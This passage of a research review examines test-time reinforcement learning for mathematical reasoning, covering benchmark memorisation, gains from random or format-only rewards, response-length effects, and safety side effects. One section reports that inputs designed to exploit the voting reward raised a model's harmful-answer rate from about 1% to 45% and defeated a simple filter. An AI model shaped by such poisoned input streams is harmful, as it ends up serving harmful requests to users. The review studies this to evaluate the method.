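| 3 | 40% | 10% | right before, wrong after |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | wrong before, right after |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | wrong before and after |

The usual measures then disagree:

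| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37% | 52% |
| Pass@8 | 75% | 67% |
| Questions with a right majority answer | 7 | 5 |

Pass@1 rises by 15 points, although the adapted model does worse on three questions and newly solves only one. Most of the gain comes from four questions that the original model already got right when it voted over several answers. The adapted model is therefore better for someone who needs one quick answer per question, but the original is better for someone who has time to take a vote.

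Wang and colleagues use a reference set of problems that the original model's vote solved, which shows when the adapted model fails on problems that were solved before. Evaluating individual questions also requires many samples per question. Lin and colleagues calculate pass@1 from four responses per question, which is enough for an average over 500 questions. But if the model gets a question right half the time, there is a 31% chance that at most one of its four responses would be correct.

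### Test questions in the training data

Qwen2.5 models, on which much of this research relies, may have seen several of the usual benchmarks before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
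| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. These figures are hard to explain without memorisation.

TTRL made its headline gains on the same three benchmarks that Qwen2.5 had partly memorised, so training might have helped the model recall answers it had already stored. But memorisation can't explain all of TTRL's results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 15 points on MATH-500, a benchmark its base version showed little sign of having memorised. In the SCRL paper's rerun, TTRL also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

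### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a separate set of mathematics problems and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| Reward of 1 for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
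| matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| putting any answer in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced a gain 79% as large as the gain from voted labels. But on AIME 2025, rewards based on true answers raised accuracy clearly more than the other rewards, which changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Much of the improvement came from the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with only 28.0% for the others. Every kind of reward raised the share of solutions with code to around 90% or more, though the share later fell when rewards were based on true answers. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%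 without training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL itself on ten models. It helped the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the Llama or OLMo models. However, Zuo and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both report gains for Llama models. Different set-ups may explain the conflict, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 36.8% on MATH-500 before training in one study and 48.6% in another. TTRL probably helps Llama models, but the gains are smaller and less reliable than for Qwen models.

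#### A test on new problems

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from meaningless rewards mainly to memorisation. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them, with 300 others for validation. Many of the answers have long decimal expansions, so an exact match would be very rare. For a response a and a true answer b, they therefore used the reward

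r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the answer is 100, a response of 99.5 earns about 0.75.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 responses from the original model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers produced small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, and these gradually disappeared as the number of steps rose to ten. The result fits the memorisation account, but long arithmetic also leaves less room for a model to improve by changing its solution style. The experiment didn't test an ordinary majority-vote reward, so it doesn't show how TTRL would do on such problems.

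#### The dispute over the cause

A random reward should have no effect on average, because each response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Shao and colleagues suspect that the gains come from GRPO's clip, which here stops training from raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its starting value, and from lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times. A token that starts at 85% cannot reach the upper limit of 102%, so only the lower limit affects it, and on average its probability rises. Training then strengthens whatever the model already does confidently. When they removed the clip, the gains became unreliable.

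Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without the clip and could fall with it, and the clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Random rewards also improved a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1, raising its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. The researchers conclude that strong models can benefit from random rewards whether or not they have memorised the test.

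The Llama result doesn't establish this. Chen and colleagues report that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. The starting score is also suspiciously low, since Zuo and colleagues measured 89.6% for the same model before any training, using a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. Chen and colleagues mention a limit of 8,192 tokens for this model, so it may mainly have learned to finish its answers sooner.

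Their theoretical argument also has a gap. If n of G responses are right, correct rewards give those responses a total advantage of n(G − n)/G before normalisation. They calculate that random rewards remove the same amount on average, which is the whole advantage for strong and weak models alike. The amount is small when nearly all responses are right, but only because the advantage itself is small. With 14 right responses out of 16, correct rewards provide 1.75 and random rewards remove 1.75, which leaves nothing on average to favour the right answers.

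In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation in a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on meaningless rewards. During training, the model gave higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo models gave lower probability to both. Strengthening or weakening certain units in the middle layers of the Qwen model raised or lowered its gains on MATH-500. On LiveMathBench the gains were small, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were right, wrong or random. This suggests that the model had only learned a better format.

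The intervention is good evidence that recall plays a part. The choice of examples is less convincing, because the study treats every question the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards as memorised. It also treats the Minerva benchmark as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues found almost no memorisation there.

A large gain for a Qwen2.5-Math model on MATH-500 is weak evidence that its training labels were informative. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including meaningless rewards as a control. For the voting loop, the control is a second run on the same questions in which a coin toss, instead of the vote, decides which answers are rewarded.

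### Learning to finish in time

Part of TTRL's gain on easy problems probably comes from learning to answer within the 3,072-token limit. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 under two such limits. Raising the limit from about 3,000 to 8,000 tokens, without any training, increased the model's score from 10.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2024 and from 60.1% to 88.1% on MATH-500.

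When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on the level 1 problems of MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Suppose that before training, the responses that finished also averaged 624 tokens and the rest hit the 3,072-token limit. About 70% would have hit the limit, because 0.7 × 3,072 + 0.3 × 624 is about 2,338. If those all counted as wrong, about 86% of the finished responses were right. That is higher than the accuracy after training, so learning to finish could account for the entire gain.

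On level 5, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 35% for finished responses before training, against 39.2% for all responses after it. Most of that gain could therefore also come from finishing more responses. These estimates are rough and probably overstate how accurate the untrained model would be if it finished every response, because it would tend to finish the easier problems. Some responses that reach the length limit may also contain a final answer followed by needless text. Zuo and colleagues did not test whether finishing more responses explains the gain. A direct test would raise the limit for both models and report how many responses still reach it.

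Xin and colleagues went further and trained models on a reward that ignores whether the answer is right. A response gets 1 for correct mathematical formatting plus a length reward. If x is its length as a fraction of the limit, the length reward is

1 − (1 − 2x)² for x up to 0.5, and 1 − 2(2x − 1)² above that.

A response of half the permitted length therefore earns the most, and one that reaches the limit earns −1. (Badly formatted responses can't earn more than 0 in total.) These are the average scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC after training on a separate set of problems:

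| Model | Untrained | Format only | Format and length | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

Rewarding only format and length gave three of the models 78% to 88% of the improvement they got from true answers, and gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a larger improvement than true answers did. Unlike the random rewards, these rewards also worked outside the Qwen family. With a different training set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from solving 5 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems to solving 12, one fewer than in TTRL's first reported result.

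Length doesn't explain everything, though. Zuo and colleagues also trained the R1-distilled Llama model with its limit of 32,768 tokens. Its accuracy rose only from 89.6% to 90.9% on MATH-500, but from 81.6% to 88.9% on AMC and from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. The AIME gain amounts to 21 more correct answers out of 120 sampled, which is too many to dismiss. Some of the AIME responses may have reached even this limit, but a model with a limit this high should gain less from shorter answers.

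### Effects on other tasks

Most checks for side effects use only mathematics benchmarks, and Zuo and colleagues found that training on one of these also improved results on others. Results on other tasks can be mixed even when the model trains on correct answers. When Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on true answers to mathematics problems, its score on short programming tasks rose from 40.5% to 52.6%, but its score at predicting a program's output fell from 27.5% to 20.9%. They did not train on votes, but their results show that testing on only one or two extra benchmarks can miss a loss.

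#### Harmful requests among the test questions

A deployed model receives requests other than mathematics problems, including some it should refuse. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, examined the effect of running TTRL on such a mixture. They used five instruction-tuned models and the AMC problems, and measured how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful requests it had not trained on. A separate safety model judged the answers.

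Training on mathematics alone changed the rate of harmful answers very little, except in one case where it fell from 35% to 5%. When harmful requests from one of three collections were added to the training questions, the rate fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, stayed the same in one and rose in one, from 82% to 94%.

They describe this as amplifying what the model already tends to do. This fits most of the results, but one model that initially gave harmful answers to 74% of requests ended at 0%. The voting method may explain this exception. The system compared only how responses ended, and refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers all end differently. Refusals can therefore win the vote even when most responses are harmful. If so, the loop amplifies the most uniform behaviour, which need not be the most common.

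The mixture also reduced what the models learned about mathematics. The table shows AMC accuracy, with the range over the three collections of harmful requests:

| Model | Untrained | Mathematics only | With harmful requests | With ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 to 13.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.0 | 37.7 | 32.3 to 36.0 | 33.7 |
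| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.2 | 10.8 | 1.2 to 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 to 21.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.5 | 14.0 | 0.0 to 9.0 | 9.5 |

The runs with mixed data were longer, so that the models saw as many mathematics problems as before. Accuracy was still lower in every case, and two of the Llama models always ended below their untrained scores. In the training logs, models reused stock phrases across unrelated problems, much like the template answers in the collapses described earlier. A lower rate of harmful answers is therefore not always a sign of better judgement. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's rate fell to 0% on one collection, but by then the model could solve almost none of the mathematics problems.

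Harmless additions also had side effects. When Khattar and colleagues mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead, all five models became more willing to answer harmful requests, by 2 to 16 points. They suggest that the loop had rewarded compliance in general.

Inputs designed to exploit the reward did more damage. In the worst case, an eight-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers rose from about 1% to 45%, and its AMC accuracy fell to 3.3%. A simple filter gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number. It worked in a test with ordinary harmful requests but failed against the designed inputs. Anyone who can add questions to the training stream can therefore influence the model, and an evaluation limited to mathematics would not show the rise in harmful answers.

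### Models and tasks in the evidence

Most of the test-time experiments use open-weight models with between half a billion and eight billion parameters. The largest model that Zuo and colleagues trained has 32 billion parameters. Its average over four benchmarks rose by 18.7 points, from 32.4% to 51.1%, compared with a gain of 14.7 points for the seven-billion-parameter model of the same series. They take this as a sign that the method scales, but results from two sizes in one family are weak evidence about models many times larger.

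Most of the tasks are competition mathematics, which suits the loop because its answers are easy to compare. On GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, the scores of the six models in the main TTRL experiments changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points. The studies of reading comprehension, images, audio and medical questions in earlier sections are fewer and mostly smaller. Zuo and colleagues leave open-ended scientific reasoning and tasks that involve many actions to future work.

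These experiments use fixed sets of questions whose answers the researchers know. A system that adapts while in use would have neither a fixed set of questions nor known answers. To make the comparisons in this section, its operators would need to keep a copy of the original model and regularly label a sample of users' questions.
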